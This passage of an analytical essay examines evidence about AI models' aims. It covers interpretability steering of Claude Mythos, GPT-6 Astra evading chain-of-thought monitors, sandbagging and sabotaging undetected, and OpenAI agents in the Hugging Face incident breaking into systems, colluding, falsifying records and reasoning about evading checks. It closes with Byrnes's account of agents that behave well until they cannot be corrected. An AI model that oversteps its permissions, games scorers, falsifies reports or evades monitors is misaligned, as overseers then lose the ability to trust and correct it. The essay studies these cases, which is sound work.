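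The summary *White-Box Interpretability* describes an experiment from the card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on stories about characters with different emotions, and used the differences to find a direction for each emotion. Adding directions for positive emotions made the model take more destructive actions, and adding directions for negative ones made it take fewer. This is causal evidence about what affects the model's behaviour, but it doesn't identify an aim, because these directions may change how readily the model takes risks without making it aim to cause damage.

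The researchers also had a version of the model describe activations in words. Because the model can invent such descriptions, the researchers gave weight to a concept only when it came up consistently at different points in the text.

Anthropic reported a more direct finding about Claude Mythos 5. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and interpretability analyses indicated that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. This rules out ignorance of the rules as the explanation but leaves open why the model broke them. It might have cared more about the user's goal than about the rule, or expected the user to approve.

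A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues that some of Anthropic's verdicts are more confident than its methods justify. Monitoring a model's written reasoning misses anything the model doesn't write down. The models that judge Claude's behaviour also come mostly from the same family, so they may agree with one another because they share assumptions. The critique doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

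OpenAI's published evidence about GPT-6 Astra relies heavily on behaviour. The *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. Without its production safeguards, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, and the test measures the models' actions rather than their statements. But A and B would both score 0% on such a test if B thought someone was watching.

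### When written reasoning reveals less

A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the easiest place to look for an aim. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it was the company's most capable widely deployed model to date. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI's researchers pushed it to evade their monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected.

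Most of these results come from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, so they show what Astra can do, not what it normally tries to do. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking reasoning. It therefore suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, since a model that needs to think at length would have to write its thoughts down. The LessWrong review *GPT-6 Astra* disputes whether OpenAI can be confident that the model can't hide reasoning this way. Finding no hidden messages is weak evidence that there are none if nobody knows how to recognise them.

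The change in monitorability also makes OpenAI's other results harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. This may be a sign of better alignment, as OpenAI believes, or the monitor may have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour. If each model misbehaved seriously in 100 tasks, and the monitor caught 80 of Sol's cases but only 40 of Astra's, Astra would get half as many flags without behaving any better. Anyone using flags to compare two models needs to know how often the monitor misses each one's misbehaviour.

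Training an agent against any monitor, whether built in or added later, can weaken the monitor. OpenAI says that preserving readable reasoning is a core goal of its research, and that the results show the need for ways to audit models beyond reading their chain of thought. There may be few good alternatives yet. The Stack quotes Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, as saying that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now".

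### What the Hugging Face agents were trying to do

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's early account was that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

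OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues studied more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They had language models label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour.

| Reason in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
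|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to work on | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents had several reasons. When the labelling model had to pick the main one, it chose the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the labels closely, and they note that the two motives were often hard to separate. An agent might want records of other attempts to learn how the scorer worked. So the evidence that nearly all the agents were interested in the scorer is stronger than the evidence about which motive was the main one.

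The agents' interest in the scorer depended on a mistaken belief. Many had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way, but they had already worked out the answers that would pass. They believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail them for how they got those answers. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have submitted the answers. Someone who knew this and saw only the agents' actions might have concluded that they wanted something other than to pass.

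Many agents also took risks with their own tasks to get information for the others. Actions that require an agent to give something up are usually better evidence of its aims than its words are. But sometimes the agent had little to lose because it already expected to fail. One agent that agreed to end its run early gave as a reason "own utility maybe already near zero". A researcher also told the investigators that agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, so helping may have been a trained habit.

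The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. At least one refused to take part for this reason, but ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. Between three and six considered alerting people, but none tried.

The agents' written reasoning is worth taking seriously because they openly planned to falsify the record of their actions and seemed unconcerned that anyone might read those plans. The reasoning is much weaker evidence about aims they didn't write down. Wijk and colleagues found frequent reasoning about evading automatic checks but only rare and weak signs of an intention to evade people, either because the agents seldom had that intention or because they seldom wrote about it.

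The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, although about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of Sol. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it didn't make clear that an agent had described a malicious change in misleadingly harmless terms. They noticed no lies in its analysis but couldn't rule them out. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that the agents had falsified, though all the examples the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

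### What forecasts or activations could have added

If each agent had forecast whether a scorer would read its transcript, scoring those forecasts would have exposed the mistaken belief without anyone having to piece it together from thousands of messages. Forecasts of the agent's own chance of passing, with and without the attack, would have revealed more about its motive. An agent that expected the attack to raise its chance from 5% to 40% could have joined for its own benefit. An agent that joined despite expecting no change must have had another reason, such as curiosity or a wish to help the others.

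Someone would have had to think of these questions in advance, which is plausible for questions about passing but less so for questions about a message board that OpenAI didn't intend to exist. The forecasts would also have had to come from the predictions the agents acted on, or at least agree with them. A broader forecast, of whether the agent would go beyond its authorised target, could have given OpenAI a warning even without revealing a motive. Sol went beyond its target in almost half the runs of OpenAI's later test, so a head trained on such runs should have given high probabilities.

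Activations could have helped identify reasons that the agents didn't write down. A researcher could restart an agent from the point where it decided to join, suppress its representation of the scorer, and see whether it still joined, then repeat the test with its representation of the other agents. If suppressing the first stopped most agents from joining and suppressing the second stopped few, this would support the METR account better than labels on text can. Each transcript could run to millions of tokens, but this test needs only the part around one decision.

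The investigators could not try this method on the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents, or even ask the model questions, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. Their investigation also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to investigate the motives behind the most serious ones and how those motives arose. To test motives in the way described here, a company would also need to keep the model available to investigators under secure conditions.

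### Byrnes's objection to agents that learn from experience

The Hugging Face agents at least reasoned in words, but the agents that Silver and Sutton describe in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* might not. Those agents would also get most of their aims from reward. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on reinforcement-learning agents, agrees that such agents are coming but objects that nobody knows how to write a reward that would make them care about people.

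Byrnes sees two ways for an agent's aims to go wrong. In specification gaming, the agent earns a high reward by doing something its designers didn't want. A health assistant rewarded for its user's fitness might, if it had the power, force the user to exercise all day. In goal misgeneralization, the agent judges a new plan by its learned value function, whose estimate can differ from the reward the plan would bring. Byrnes gives the example of people who avoid an addictive drug because they judge it to be bad in advance, and so never find out how rewarding it would feel.

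Developers currently deal with such problems by noticing bad behaviour and changing the reward or the training environment. Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time and to produce impressive products. The approach would fail once an agent could plan well enough to avoid correction, for example by behaving well until nobody could stop it.

Byrnes thinks language models give people false comfort about whether AI agents will be kind. Pretraining makes a model imitate people, so it picks up much of their kindness along with their words. An agent that learns from reward and sees a man queue for ice cream learns that queuing gets ice cream, but it doesn't start wanting to fit in or to treat the man well. Byrnes therefore expects that a capable agent trained by reward would by default only pretend to be kind.

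Silver and Sutton's adjustable combination of signals is a partial reply, because user feedback could correct a bad reward before it did much damage. Byrnes answers that choosing among combinations doesn't help if every one leads a powerful agent to do something terrible. His objection is strong if the signals are heart rate and step count. It is harder to judge for rewards nobody has designed yet, and he thinks a good one probably exists, partly because some clever and ambitious people have good values.

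Another reply is that commercial pressure will force developers to solve specification gaming, because an agent that cheats at its work is of little use. This pressure gives them a reason to fix the cheating they can detect, but B never cheats when someone is reviewing its work, so its owner would see nothing to fix.

The dispute therefore depends largely on whether people could discover an agent's aims before it could avoid correction. Until then, explicit forecasts could help. If the health assistant had to forecast its user's distress under each plan, a doctor could reject a plan that would make the user fitter but less happy. But an agent that aimed to get its plan approved would have a reason to look for plans whose harm the forecasts missed.
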